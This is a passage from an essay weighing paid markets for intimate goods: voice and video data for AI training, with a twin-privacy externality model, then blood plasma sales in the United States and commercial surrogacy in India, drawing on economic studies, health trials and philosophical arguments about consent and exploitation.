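If Beth keeps her data private, Anna won't sell hers for less than $75. If Beth sells, Anna loses $61 of privacy that she can't get back. She would lose only another $33 by selling her own data, so she will accept $33. Beth reasons the same way about Anna. Each therefore sells for $33 and loses $94 of privacy, which leaves her $61 worse off than if neither had sold.

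If knowing each trait exactly is worth $100 to the developer, it pays $67 for information worth $125, so it gains $58, less than half of what the twins lose. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues find that both people sell at an overall loss when they value their privacy at between 1 and 4/(2 − r²)² times what the information is worth to the buyer. The upper limit is about 2.8 when r = 0.9, and beyond it the buyer can't afford to buy from both. When the ratio is below 1, the sales do more good than harm in total, though the buyer may keep most of the benefit.

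The twins could avoid this loss if each trusted the other to refuse, because neither would then accept $33. The model assumes that the buyer gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is possible, but the result here doesn't depend on that assumption. The developer can offer Anna slightly more than $75, which is worth taking whatever Beth does, and then offer Beth $33. It pays about $108 in total, still less than $125, and both twins still end up worse off than if neither had sold.

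The result depends heavily on how alike people are. At a correlation of 0.5, which is probably closer to the figure for identical twins' personalities, Beth's sale lowers Anna's price by only 18%. Strangers are even less alike, but there are many of them. If the trait has a correlation of 0.3 between any two people, one stranger's sale removes 4.5% of the uncertainty about you. A hundred strangers' sales remove about 28%, which is close to the most that any number of strangers could remove.

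People also differ in how much they value their privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine one community of ten people who value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their data, and another ten who value theirs more. The first ten always sell. Even if the correlation between members of different communities is only 0.1, their condition implies that closing the market would do more good than harm once the second ten value their privacy at about 3.5 times what their data is worth to the platform. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

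One proposed remedy is an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever would help predict other people. This could work for a company that wants to target the seller with advertisements, but it would ruin most training data, because a model is supposed to learn what people have in common.

The model also fits some buyers of intimate data better than others. A developer that uses calls to teach a machine how people hesitate has no interest in Anna's or Beth's traits, and may never apply what it learns to either of them. A company that wants to detect depression from a voice is much closer to the buyer in the model, especially if it sells the results to employers or insurers. Nobody seems to have measured the correlations or the value of privacy for recorded calls, so we can't conclude from the model that selling them does more harm than good.

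### Whose consent is needed

Both twins agreed to sell, and nobody lied to them. Each made a sensible choice given what the other was doing, yet both would prefer that the developer had never made an offer. So a market may leave all its sellers worse off even if everyone in it consents. Neon's pitch is that companies already know everything about you. This may be partly true, in part because other people have sold their data.

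It doesn't follow that Anna wrongs Beth by selling. If she did, Beth could presumably also forbid Anna to publish a memoir about her own depression or to join a medical study of twins, since both would reveal much about Beth. People would have little control over their own lives if every relative had a veto over such choices. Medical research also reveals facts about strangers. The studies that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s revealed something about every smoker, including those who would have refused to take part, and life insurers later charged smokers more. Hardly anyone thinks the people in those studies needed other smokers' permission.

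Anna also doesn't betray Beth's confidence if the developer only infers something about Beth from Anna's own trait. Beth's complaint is mostly against whoever uses the inference. An insurer that raises her premium does her the same harm whether it got Anna's data from a marketplace, a memoir or a gift. Since 2008 American law has forbidden health insurers and employers to use genetic information against people, which protects Beth without restricting what Anna may do. But the law doesn't cover life insurance or guesses about someone's mood from the sound of their voice.

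Unlike a private collection of calls, the smoking studies were public, so smokers could read them and quit. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), which models consumers who share data with a firm, finds that the externality is negative if consumers learn nothing from one another's data, because each person's sharing then only helps the firm learn about the others. If a developer finds that a certain voice tremor comes years before Parkinson's disease and publishes the finding, Beth can see a doctor. If the developer keeps the finding for its clients, they may know more about her health than she does.

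### Workers who train their replacements

Film of a packer's hands can affect packers who never appear in it. Ponni, who is 55 and makes flower garlands by a road in Bengaluru, took money to film her work with a phone on her forehead. She told the news agency AFP that the next generation in her trade "will face a problem" (Dawn, *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich*, 2026). She may well retire before a robot can make a garland, in which case the risk would fall on younger workers.

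That risk may be some way off. An official of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that robots fold T-shirts successfully only about 70 to 80% of the time, while factory robots complete their much simpler tasks 99.9% of the time. But in February Nvidia reported that more than 20,000 hours of first-person video, an amount Micro1's contributors film in about four days, had improved success at tasks such as rolling T-shirts by more than 50%.

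Low wages also offer some protection against being replaced by robots. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). One household robot on sale costs $20,000, or more than 18 years of that wage, not counting electricity. A critic of the trade and the head of Objectways, the company gathering the footage, both told NPR that robots would cost more than people in India. But Objectways' customers are mostly American, and Kirubakaran could still lose her job to a robot in the United States if it became cheaper to pack the aprons there.

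A packer who refuses to be filmed doesn't protect anyone's job, because the company can film the person next to her. Anna's refusal is just as ineffective once Beth has sold. But the harms differ, because if robots make aprons cheaper, shoppers or factory owners gain at least part of what packers lose, whereas the twins' loss of privacy was greater than anyone's gain. Ordinary competition regularly harms workers in the same way that the robots would. If it were wrong to sell a skill that might put others out of work, it would also have been wrong to invent the sewing machine or write a manual for it.

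So Ponni does nothing wrong by selling her data, and the people who profit from the robots have more reason than she does to help those who lose their jobs. India's government may not be able to help them. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, told NPR he doubted that the country could retrain workers and change its policies quickly enough.

Many of the people in such footage have sold nothing. Kirubakaran had worn a camera three times before NPR's reporter told her what it was for. Other Indian factory workers have to film themselves for no extra pay, according to Ohio State University's notice *IPR affiliate Madhumita Dutta quoted in The Guardian* (2026). At a garment factory outside Delhi, managers said that head cameras would impress clients and lead to pay rises. The tailors prised the cameras open, played the memory cards on their phones and found recordings of everything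 they had said, according to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). These workers have a complaint against their employers whether or not the footage ever helps a robot learn to sew.

### What outsiders gain

The head of Objectways says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting solar panels in remote places and pulling the stems off chillies. A household robot could let a disabled person get dressed without waiting for a carer. Calls that people sell can help a speech model recognise accents it used to get wrong, including those of people who would never sell a call.

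Such benefits can change whether a market does more good than harm. Acemoglu and colleagues include all the social benefits of data in its value to the platform. In the twins' case, the two sales leave the twins and the developer $63 worse off in total, so the sales benefit people overall if the model they help to train is worth more than $63 to everyone else.

Each twin would still be $61 worse off. That loss is easier to accept if they will use the model themselves, as someone with a strong accent might. Ponni's younger colleagues are unlikely to own a robot that makes garlands, so they probably wouldn't get that benefit.

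## What paid plasma shows

People have sold blood plasma for much longer than they have sold recordings of their phone calls, so researchers have had more time to study what happens to the sellers. Plasma is the liquid part of blood. Drug companies extract antibodies and clotting proteins from it to treat people with weak immune systems, haemophilia or severe burns. A year's treatment can take about 130 donations for someone born with a weak immune system and about 1,200 for someone with haemophilia, according to *Blood Money*, a working paper on the finances of people who sell plasma (Dooley and Gallagher, 2022).

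At a commercial centre, a machine draws blood from the seller's arm, spins it to separate the plasma and returns the rest. A visit usually takes about 90 minutes. Because the red cells go back into the body, American rules let people give plasma twice a week but whole blood only once every eight weeks. The industry calls these sellers donors, though American tax law treats the payment as income from a sale.

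### The American market

The United States had 1,204 plasma centres in April 2026 (Eder, 2026, *FDA Review of Biologics License Applications (BLA) for Blood and Source Plasma*), up from about 400 in 2012. They supply around 70% of the world's plasma. Americans gave a record 62.5 million litres in 2025, 8% more than the year before (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Selling blood plasma for money is becoming a side hustle*).

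*How Plasma Donations Are Helping to Pay Some Americans' Bills* (Lee, 2025) reports that pay ranges from $30 to more than $100 a visit. Peter Jaworski, who co-wrote *Markets without Limits*, studies the plasma industry and has at times been its paid consultant. He calculates that American sellers received $4.7 billion in 2025. At about 215,000 visits a day, that is roughly $60 a visit.

Plasma centres pay more per visit to people who come often. At B Positive, a chain of 12 centres around Philadelphia, people who give the largest amount of plasma get $45 for their first visit of the week and $90 for their second. In August 2026 the company added $50 for anyone who came eight times in the month. Over four weeks that month, someone who came once a week would have earned $180 and someone who came twice a week $590, an average of more than $100 for each of the four extra visits.

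Companies want people to return partly because a safety rule bars manufacturers from using a person's first donation until a second one, given within six months, has also passed tests for HIV and hepatitis. Such precautions seem to have dealt with Titmuss's fear of infected blood, since Dooley and Gallagher report no confirmed infections from plasma medicines in two decades. But the bonuses reward donating twice a week, far more often than the rule requires.

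### Who sells plasma

In *The Interlinkage between Blood Plasma Donation and Poverty in the United States* (2021), Ochoa, Shaefer and Grogan-Kaylor mapped every commercial plasma centre in the country against census data. They found that centres were more likely to be in urban neighbourhoods with high poverty. Centres were also more common where many residents were Black or Hispanic, but that comparison didn't adjust for other differences between neighbourhoods, including poverty. The map also doesn't show who goes to the centres.

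Dooley and Gallagher found in national surveys that plasma sellers tended to be young, with less education, lower incomes and worse credit scores than other people. About 70% said they sold plasma mainly to pay for essentials, emergencies or debts, and 19% mainly for extras. Selling plasma requires no car or particular skill, unlike much casual work, and it pays quickly. Gallagher told Lee that someone can get a $50 card at a centre in under two hours, while a new job at Starbucks might not pay for two weeks.

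Some people sell plasma only once, but University of Colorado Boulder's *Plasma donations* reports that a tenth of the sellers surveyed had gone at least 40 times in six months. Dooley and Gallagher estimate that about a million Americans supplied half the world's plasma in 2019.

Analidis Ochoa has since collected 300 survey responses from sellers and interviewed 36 of them. In *Emerging Economic Coping Strategies amidst a Growing Market for Human Blood Plasma* (2026), Ochoa reports that the two largest income groups were households with less than $10,000 a year (21.7%) and households with more than $100,000 (20%). People at every income level commonly said that hardship or the cost of living had led them to sell. Ochoa recruited people at plasma centres, through referrals and on Facebook, so the percentages may be very different among sellers in general. Ochoa concludes that more middle-income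 people are selling, but a single survey can't establish a trend.

In March 2026 the New York Times published an analysis, which TribLive reprinted, comparing current plasma centres with those open in September 2021. Centres had since appeared in more than 100 middle-class neighbourhoods, meaning those with above-average incomes for their city but outside the richest tenth. Joseph Briseño, who earns about $50,000 a year as a supervisor at a waste disposal company, sells plasma in a Houston suburb on two of his days off. He described selling plasma as "not something I am the most proud of".

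Briseño is far from destitute, but he had been using his savings to keep up with rising prices. Sellers like him are evidence that some people who aren't among the poorest would accept such an offer, but they don't show that sellers have plenty of other ways to pay their bills.

### Payday loans and shop visits

Dooley and Gallagher wanted to know how a plasma centre affects the finances of people who live near it. They couldn't simply compare areas with and without centres, because companies choose poor, densely populated neighbourhoods with many high-interest lenders. Instead, they worked out when centres had opened between 2014 and 2021, and compared areas where one had just opened with areas that got one at another time. The estimated effect of an opening is

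(change where the centre opened) − (change in the comparison areas over the same period)

This method assumes that borrowing and shopping would have changed in the same way in both groups of areas if no centre had opened. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the centres opened.

In the published version of the study, Dooley and Gallagher (2024) found that demand for payday loans fell by over 13% among young borrowers after a plasma centre opened nearby. These are small loans due within weeks, typically at an annual rate of about 400%. At that rate, borrowing $400 costs about $60 every two weeks, roughly what a plasma centre pays per visit. Visits to nearby shops also rose by over 4% after a centre opened.

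In the working paper's sample of people on file with a credit bureau for high-interest lenders, just under 4% of those under 35 applied for a payday loan in a given quarter. The opening of a nearby plasma centre reduced that share by about half a percentage point, or 5 people in every 1,000. Most people near a centre never sell plasma, so the effect on those who do is probably much larger.

Dooley and Gallagher estimate that plasma centres save American households between $180 million and $230 million a year in borrowing costs. That is only about $60 to $75 for each of the roughly 3 million people who sold plasma in 2019, so sellers gain far more from the payments themselves. The centres also didn't help existing borrowers repay their loans faster. The benefit went mainly to occasional borrowers who could now avoid a loan.

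The rise in shop visits suggests that people had more to spend as well as less need to borrow. Dooley and Gallagher measured visits with location data from mobile phones and found increases at both restaurants and grocery stores. But not every visit leads to a purchase, and some of the extra visitors may have been in the area only because they were selling plasma. The working paper had put the rise at 7 to 10%, so its size is less certain than that of the fall in loan applications, for which the estimate hardly changed between the two versions.

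The study is good evidence against the claim that selling plasma leaves people financially worse off. A seller who avoids a payday loan saves the interest, and someone who gets $60 for plasma doesn't have to repay it.

The researchers warned in their working paper that the results "do not speak to consumer welfare", meaning whether sellers are better off overall, because neither researchers nor sellers know the true cost of giving plasma. The study measured the effects on borrowing over four years, in which someone who sells twice a week at $60 a visit earns about $25,000. If selling plasma made that person ill in the sixth year, the study's figures would include the benefit of the money but not the illness.

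### The health of people who sell often

Doctors know more about the immediate effects. Some people feel faint or tired, or get bruises, but serious reactions are rare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated the deaths of 34 people who had given plasma between 2016 and 2020 and found no link to the donations. In August 2026 the Spanish company Grifols paused plasma collection in Canada after two people died following donations in Winnipeg. In *Donating plasma for good reasons*, Bob Cox (2026), who had given plasma in the city almost weekly for 15 years, reports that the health authorities found no link in these cases either. The authorities raised concerns about how staff monitored alarms, and issued a non-compliance order against one clinic.

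Researchers know much less about how selling plasma twice a week for years affects health. The United States has allowed up to 104 donations a year since at least 2000, according to NOTUS's *Americans Can’t Afford Not to Sell Their Plasma*. The first randomised trial of how repeated donation affects general health came out in 2023 and lasted 12 weeks.

*Effects of plasmapheresis frequency on health status and exercise performance in men*, by Mortier, Khoudary and colleagues, reports on that trial, which compared 63 men in Belgium. Some gave plasma twice a week, some three times a month and some once a month. Others thought they were giving plasma, but a machine gave them salt water while a screen hid their arm.

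Among the men who gave twice a week, the level of the main type of antibody in the blood fell by 38%. Nine of the 16 ended below the normal range. Their blood pressure didn't change, and the researchers found no effect on exercise performance.

The same men's iron stores fell by 60%, which is surprising if the machine returns the red cells. The tests may explain part of the fall, because the researchers took 30 millilitres of whole blood at each donation. That adds up to as much as 720 millilitres over 24 donations, more than people usually lose when they give whole blood once. The antibody result is harder to explain away, and it may understate the effect on some Americans, because the Belgian men gave at most 650 millilitres of plasma at a time, while Dooley and Gallagher report an American limit of 880 for heavier people.

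A second trial, *The effect of plasma donation frequency on total serum protein* (2025), followed 120 men for 16 weeks. Those who gave plasma three times a fortnight had clearly lower antibody levels than those who gave only whole blood, once every three months. Many measurements took more than four weeks after the last donation to return to normal, though nobody had more than mild side effects.

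Having fewer antibodies doesn't necessarily make people ill. Kaspersen, Barkos and colleagues (2026), in *Plasma donation rates and infection risk*, compared donation frequency with infections among 45,615 unpaid donors in Denmark. They expected frequent donors to have more infections, but people who gave six to eight times in 90 days had about half the infection rate of those who gave once.

The frequent donors also had fewer broken ankles and dislocated joints. Giving plasma can't prevent such injuries, so these donors were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. People who fall ill also tend to stop giving. Kaspersen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that giving plasma prevents infections or is harmless. Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about the most frequent American sellers, who can give about 25 times in 90 days.

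Studies backed by the industry have a similar weakness. The industry's trade association, the Plasma Protein Therapeutics Association (PPTA, 2026), reports that American donors rated their health about as highly as new donors did, however often they gave. But people who became ill from donating frequently would probably have stopped before the survey. The association adds that most people who quit cite convenience rather than health, which is somewhat reassuring.

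The PPTA is now sponsoring a study that will follow about 2,090 donors for up to two years. According to its registration, Westat's *Associations Between Frequent Plasmapheresis, Biomarkers, and Health Outcomes*, the study "aims to confirm a lack of negative health effects", an odd aim for a study that should test whether such effects exist. Regular blood tests will make it more informative than a questionnaire, but participants will still choose how often they donate. In England, researchers hope to recruit about 6,500 donors for a trial, registered with ISRCTN, in which the researchers will decide how often each person donates. That should make it easier to separate the effects of donation from the good health of people who keep donating.

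Until such results arrive, sellers are accepting a risk that nobody has measured, and no company can tell them the chance of harm after ten years. But Gallagher points out that sellers may assume the government based the twice-weekly limit on clear scientific evidence. Sellers who believe this misunderstand an important part of the deal, and centres could correct this by telling them how little research there is.

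Ochoa found that other sellers carried on because they needed the money, even though they had blackouts, nausea and fatigue and feared for their long-term health. Their situation is closer to what concerns Al and colleagues, who want to protect people who understand a risk and would rather not take it. It doesn't meet Emanuel's definition of undue inducement, because the money hadn't stopped them from seeing the danger. The bonuses add to the pressure by paying most for the second visit in a week, and trials have found that antibody levels fall further the more often people give plasma.

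Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman and physician, told NOTUS, "until I see the detriment, why would I make more regulations?" That is reasonable for a danger that would quickly become obvious, but a slow decline in plasma sellers' health could go unnoticed for decades unless somebody pays to look for it, since sellers are often poor and stop selling when they feel unwell.

### Whether the pay is fair

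Kathleen McLaughlin, a journalist who wrote a book about the industry, depends on a medicine made from plasma. She doesn't want the trade to end, but she thinks sellers should be paid more and rates should be standard. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that pricing isn't transparent, that the companies' profit margins are "crazy" and that the bonuses turn selling into a game.

Jaworski thinks the pay is fair. In an interview with the Immune Deficiency Foundation, an American patients' group, he said a litre of plasma sells for about $170 to $190, and the person who gave it gets $50 to $70. Tests cost about $15, and needles and other supplies another $10. After wages, rent and electricity for the freezers, the company keeps $15 to $20.

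Those figures leave out the profit on the medicines, and the companies that own most of the centres also make medicines from the plasma. Jaworski therefore also compares sellers' pay with the companies' earnings, and he calls the split almost even. In 2025 American sellers received $4.7 billion, while the companies earned between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion from American plasma before interest and tax.

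But Jaworski compares everything the sellers were paid with what the companies had left after most of their costs. Sellers have costs too, including their time, discomfort and any harm to their health. If the average seller gets $60 but would have accepted $40, only $20 of the payment is a gain, and sellers gain about $1.6 billion in total. That would be 20% to 33% of the combined gain, depending on which profit figure is right. Nobody knows the minimum that sellers would accept, so the true share could be higher or lower.

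Jaworski also points out that a 90-minute visit pays much more than the minimum wage, which is $15.92 an hour in New Jersey. For someone who lives next door to a centre, $50 for 90 minutes is about $33 an hour. Maleka Evans, a single mother who packs boxes in a warehouse, takes a 45-minute bus ride and then walks for another 45 minutes to reach hers. If the journey home takes as long, she spends four and a half hours earning $50, or about $11 an hour, not counting time in the queue. Employers don't usually pay for commuting either, but few workers commute for twice as long as they work.

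Wertheimer would ask what sellers would get in a competitive market where nobody was badly informed. Four companies ran 85.5% of American centres in 2021, which may keep pay down, although two centres a mile apart in the same suburb presumably compete for people like Briseño. The missing health research is a bigger obstacle to answering Wertheimer's question. $60 might look generous if selling twice a week for ten years turned out to be harmless, but many sellers would want far more, or wouldn't sell at all, if it often damaged people's immune systems.

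### Countries that import paid plasma

The World Health Organization recommends that countries rely on unpaid donors, and most countries don't allow payment for plasma. According to Jaworski, only five countries collect enough plasma for their own patients: the United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic. All five let centres pay donors. He told Texas Public Radio's *Blood Work* that without payment, thousands of people around the world would die for lack of antibody treatment.

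Payment probably explains much of why these countries collect so much plasma, but limits on how often people can donate matter too. The PPTA itself credits the high American limit with helping patients abroad, and says the United States supplies about 48% of the plasma used in the rest of the world. This fits with the American share of 70% of all plasma if Americans use about 42% of the world's supply and export the other 28%.

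Jaworski accuses countries of hypocrisy for banning payment for plasma while importing medicines made from paid plasma. When a French or Belgian hospital buys medicine made from American plasma, part of the price goes to American plasma sellers. He argues that these countries therefore do pay for plasma and have only decided not to pay their own citizens.

The strength of this charge depends on why a country bans payment. If it thinks paying for plasma exploits poor people, then by its own reasoning, importing paid plasma exploits poor Americans instead, under rules that let them give four times as often as European guidelines recommend. The charge is much weaker against a country worried about losing its own volunteers, since paying Americans is unlikely to put off donors elsewhere.

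Other countries ban payment on the grounds that plasma should be a gift. In *The Milken Institute Review on blood and plasma, and altruism*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) replies that someone can be paid for plasma "and still be an altruist". McLaughlin says that hardly anyone sells purely out of altruism and that money always comes first. Many sellers seem to have both motives. Brittany Barr's husband began selling plasma at a centre in New Jersey after a friend with kidney failure needed plasma treatment, and the family used the money for groceries and phone bills.

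A country fairly accused of hypocrisy could still collect more plasma from volunteers instead of paying donors. Denmark has greatly increased its unpaid collections, though Jaworski doubts it will meet its own needs soon. Doing without imports can also be expensive. Dooley and Gallagher cite an estimate that antibody medicine made from Australian donors' plasma costs Australia about three times as much as the imported version.

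A country that needs to import plasma medicine but worries about the people selling their plasma could ask that they give no more often than its own rules allow. American centres would then need more people to supply the same amount, and the medicine would probably cost more. According to Jaworski, patients in Africa and South America already get very little of it. A higher price could make treatment even harder for them to get.

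## What paid surrogacy shows

Someone who regrets selling plasma can stop selling it, but a surrogate has agreed to nine months of pregnancy and a birth for other people, and may feel very differently about the agreement by the end. People who sell private conversations may also come to care more about what they sold than they did when they signed.

In gestational surrogacy, the surrogate carries an embryo made from the egg and sperm of the intended parents or donors, so she has no genetic link to the child. In traditional surrogacy, which is now less common, she provides the egg. A commercial surrogate earns a fee. An unpaid surrogate, whom lawyers usually call altruistic, may receive only her expenses, but these can be substantial. *The advantages and disadvantages of altruistic and commercial surrogacy in India* (Hibino, 2023) cites a 2015 British report that put average expenses at £10,859,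 more than twice what commercial surrogates in India typically earned.

### Anderson and Satz on surrogacy

In *Is Women's Labor a Commodity?* (1990), Elizabeth Anderson objected that a surrogacy contract requires a woman to suppress feelings she may rightly develop. Pregnant women often come to love the child they are carrying, but a surrogate has to treat that love as a problem because she has already promised to give the child away.

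Blazier and Janssens (2020), in *Regulating the international surrogacy market*, reply that Anderson relies on a convention about what pregnancy is for. Much other paid work also involves affection. Parry (2018), in *Surrogate labour*, compares surrogates with nursery workers, whom parents pay to care for babies only a few months old. Nobody concludes that a nursery worker should be unpaid because she may grow fond of a child and never see it again after the summer.

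These are good replies if Anderson means that every pregnancy ought to end in love, but her objection can be made without that assumption. Some surrogates will come to love the child, and a woman can't be sure beforehand whether she will. A surrogacy clinic also has a reason to discourage that attachment, while a nursery has no reason to discourage its staff from growing fond of the children.

Something similar can happen to people who sell emotional data. Suppose a man agrees to record his weekly calls with his mother for a year, with her permission, and in the third month she learns that she is dying. He expected to sell small talk but is now selling their last conversations. If he loses the whole fee by stopping early, he has a financial reason to keep treating the calls as a product when he has good reason not to. A contract that let him stop and keep the money for the calls already delivered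 would largely meet Anderson's objection. Payment can also pressure people to show feelings rather than set them aside, as it would for the widow whose recording was sent back because she hadn't cried.

In *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor* (1992), Debra Satz argues that paid surrogacy worsens inequality between the sexes in a society that has long let other people control women's bodies. A man who sells sperm keeps control of his body, while a surrogate lets other people decide what she eats, where she travels and which medical treatment she has. Satz would object much less to the same contract in a society where men and women were equals. She rejects the argument that payment violates a natural meaning of pregnancy, because not all pregnant women bond with the fetus and some choose abortion.

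### Wilkinson on pay and consent

In *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* (2015), the philosopher Stephen Wilkinson asks whether couples from rich countries exploit surrogates in poor ones. He thinks exploitation normally has two parts: the exploited person gets too little or bears too much, and her consent is defective. If a surrogate validly consents to low pay, he would say that the couple treats her unfairly but doesn't exploit her. His disagreement with philosophers such as Wertheimer is therefore partly about how to use the word "exploitation".

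He cites fees of $2,000 to $10,000 for Indian surrogates, compared with $20,000 to $30,000 for Americans. Living costs explain some of the gap, and he admits nobody knows exactly what a fair fee would be. But governments could enforce better pay and conditions, or clinics could adopt something like Fair Trade standards.

The bioethicist Françoise Baylis worries that higher pay could become an undue inducement. Wilkinson mostly disagrees, because a woman who dislikes the thought of being a surrogate may still think it worth doing to get a house. But he accepts that desperate people may overestimate what a large sum will do for them.

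Wilkinson is more troubled by poverty when somebody is to blame for it. If a man threatens to kill you unless you give his sister a kidney, your consent is invalid, even if the surgeon knows nothing about the threat. A cancer patient who must choose between surgery and death has equally bad options, but her consent is valid because nobody created the danger to get her to agree. He thinks a government that knowingly leaves women to choose between bad jobs and destitution, when it owes them something better, is somewhat like the man making the threat. An Indian surrogate's consent may therefore be defective even though the intended parents threatened nobody.

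Wilkinson still finds the case for a ban weak, and uses an example from the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards to show why. Kidnappers demand a ransom for a child, and the parents want to pay. The parents' consent is plainly not free, but it would be absurd for the police to stop them for that reason, since the rule about consent exists to protect people like them. Wilkinson adds that a ban would drive some surrogacy underground, and that poor women's consent to other jobs is flawed in the same way.

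Governments sometimes forbid ransoms because paying them encourages more kidnapping. Paid surrogacy would be similar if a state neglected poor women's other prospects because surrogacy was bringing in money. Baylis accuses India of promoting surrogacy to foreigners without tackling the poverty behind it, but this one trade seems unlikely to have kept Indian women poor. Baylis's better argument for a ban is that governments can stop a new kind of exploitation before it becomes normal, even if they can't abolish the old kinds. Wilkinson accepts that this argument is coherent, but it leaves open what the women would do instead.

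### Inside the Indian clinics

India allowed commercial surrogacy from 2002 and never made its guidelines for clinics binding. Parry did four years of fieldwork there and drew on interviews with 123 people in the fertility business, including surrogates, egg and sperm donors, doctors and intended parents. Surrogates earned about £4,000 to £5,000, more than five years' income from their previous jobs. Some bought a house or paid for their daughters' education, and most had never before earned more than their husbands. One clinic director claimed to turn away 14 applicants for every woman accepted.

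The women knew what they would earn but much less about what doctors would do to them. Many had little idea how many embryos a doctor would implant, or didn't realize that the doctor might later abort one or more fetuses if several developed. Parry regards this as bad medical practice that regulators could correct, and thinks surrogacy compares well with the women's alternatives, such as handling toxic chemicals in a tannery for less than $2 a day.

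Saravanan (2013), in *An ethnomethodological approach to examine exploitation*, describes a single clinic in western India in much more detail, drawing on interviews with 13 surrogates, four intended parents and two doctors between August 2009 and April 2010. The clinic required surrogates to live in its hostels throughout the pregnancy, let them see their children only on Sundays, and gave them no copy of their contract. The surrogates said that doctors delivered all the babies by caesarean section, and that the clinic politely turned down women who seemed assertive.

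The standard fee was 250,000 rupees, about 23% of what the clinic charged the intended parents. The clinic paid it in stages:

| When the clinic paid | Rupees | Share of the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly allowance over nine months | 22,500 | 9% |
| After the fourth month | 25,000 | 10% |
| After the eighth month | 25,000 | 10% |
| On handing over the baby | 177,500 | 71% |

A woman who lost the pregnancy after six months would have received 40,000 rupees, or 16% of the fee. One American client liked this arrangement because it gave the surrogate "a good incentive" to look after the baby. Another client wanted to pay her surrogate more than 500,000 rupees, but a doctor talked her out of it because other surrogates might begin to expect the same.

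One surrogate, who agreed to a fee of 250,000 rupees, told Saravanan that she would have refused even ten times as much if she had been well off, but that she was desperate enough to have accepted a third of that fee. Her agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the fee was fair.

The doctor told Saravanan that surrogates never develop feelings for the child, so there was nothing for a counsellor to resolve. This view is like those Anderson's article describes. Yet one surrogate and her husband looked after a baby girl for three weeks until the intended parents arrived from Europe, took the child and left without meeting the surrogate again. Another surrogate was waiting for photographs the parents had promised. When a third cried after the handover, a nurse scolded her.

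Evidence from the clinic also gives some support to Satz's view. When Saravanan visited the surrogates at home afterwards, all of them were planning another surrogacy, and some of their husbands had given up work and were pressing them to do it. The surrogates Parry studied, by contrast, gained standing in their families by earning so much. Both outcomes were probably common. A large payment gives a woman more power at home only if she can decide whether to earn it again.

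### Depression before and after the birth

Lamba, Jadva and colleagues (2018), in *The psychological well-being and prenatal bonding of gestational surrogates*, compared 50 surrogates from a clinic in Mumbai with 69 women who were expecting their own babies. They interviewed the women during pregnancy and again four to six months after the birth, when 45 surrogates and 49 mothers took part. During pregnancy, 36% of the surrogates and 14% of the mothers had scores indicating severe depression. After the birth, the figures were 27% and 13%.

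The surrogates were more depressed, but giving up the baby doesn't seem to have worsened their depression. Nobody had measured it before they became pregnant, so it may have started earlier. About a third of them had no husband, compared with one of the 69 mothers, and they had less schooling, so surrogacy may explain none of the difference.

Surrogates thought about the baby less and talked to it less than the mothers did, but they took more care over their diet and health. Surrogates who bonded more with the baby were no more depressed than the others. This counts against the common prediction that attachment to the baby will make the handover traumatic. It doesn't refute Anderson, who thinks it wrong to make a woman suppress her love even if she copes well.

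Depression after the birth was more common among surrogates who had lacked support, hidden the pregnancy or faced criticism for it. All 50 surrogates had hidden the pregnancy from most or all people. Satisfaction with the fee, which 74% expressed, made no clear difference to depression. All the surrogates wanted to meet the baby and its parents afterwards, but about two thirds never saw the baby.

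None of the 50 criticised life in the surrogate hostel, whereas Saravanan's interviewees complained of poor food, overcrowding and water shortages. The Mumbai hostel may have been better. But the interviews took place at the clinic, and its medical director was one of the researchers. Clinics can also choose which researchers to let in. For *The social paradoxes of commercial surrogacy in developing countries*, researchers approached 37 Indian clinics and agencies, and only five put them in touch with surrogates. If the worst clinics refused, the published studies make the trade look better than it was.

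### India's move to unpaid surrogacy

In November 2015 India stopped foreigners from coming for surrogacy. A bill introduced the following year would also have forbidden Indian couples to pay a fee and allowed only a close relative to act as a surrogate. The law Parliament passed in December 2021 dropped the rule about relatives but kept the ban on fees.

Hibino visited India eight times between 2010 and 2018 and interviewed doctors, officials, activists, former surrogates and brokers. The first part of the reform made the terms worse for women who continued as surrogates, because their pay fell after the foreigners left. A broker in Mumbai who had been a surrogate herself said she would pay bribes and carry on if the government banned payment. She was already looking into moving Indian surrogates to another country for the embryo transfer and the birth, where they would be far from home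 and might have no legal protection.

Nayana Patel, who ran a large clinic in Anand, said that only 25 of her 1,000 cases involved a surrogate from the couple's own family. Patel had a financial reason to oppose the bill, but the figure is believable because many Indian couples would rather hide their infertility from relatives than ask them for help.

A relative who does agree may not have had much choice. Hibino warns that families could pressure women who have little standing in them. Parry and Ghoshal (2018), in *Regulation of surrogacy in India*, think daughters-in-law would be especially exposed to this pressure, and add that a relative who changed her mind during the pregnancy could permanently damage her place in the family. She would also lose her wages if she had to leave her job. Refusing can be harder for a daughter-in-law than for a commercial surrogate dealing with strangers,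 because she may have to go on living with her husband's parents after turning them down.

These are predictions, since Hibino's fieldwork ended before the law took effect and didn't measure how many relatives had felt pressure. Hibino also sees advantages in using a relative as the surrogate, because she is more likely to get good care and to see the child grow up. Banning fees removes the pressure from a husband who wants to live on his wife's payment, but it doesn't help a woman whose family wants the baby itself.

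### American surrogates and medical risk

Paid surrogacy looks different in the United States. Blazier and Janssens cite research in which American surrogates, including paid ones, said their main motive was altruism. Lamba and colleagues cite American and British studies in which most surrogates were able to hand over the child, and note that surrogates in Western countries haven't shown lasting psychological harm. The samples were often small. One American study compared 21 surrogates with 21 other pregnant women and found the surrogates less attached to the fetus.

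Western clinics also screen candidates for mental illness, and Indian clinics usually didn't, so some of the difference may come from which women the clinics accept. Even so, the American evidence makes it hard to blame the fee for what Saravanan saw. American surrogates earned far more than Indian surrogates and didn't have to spend the pregnancy in a hostel.

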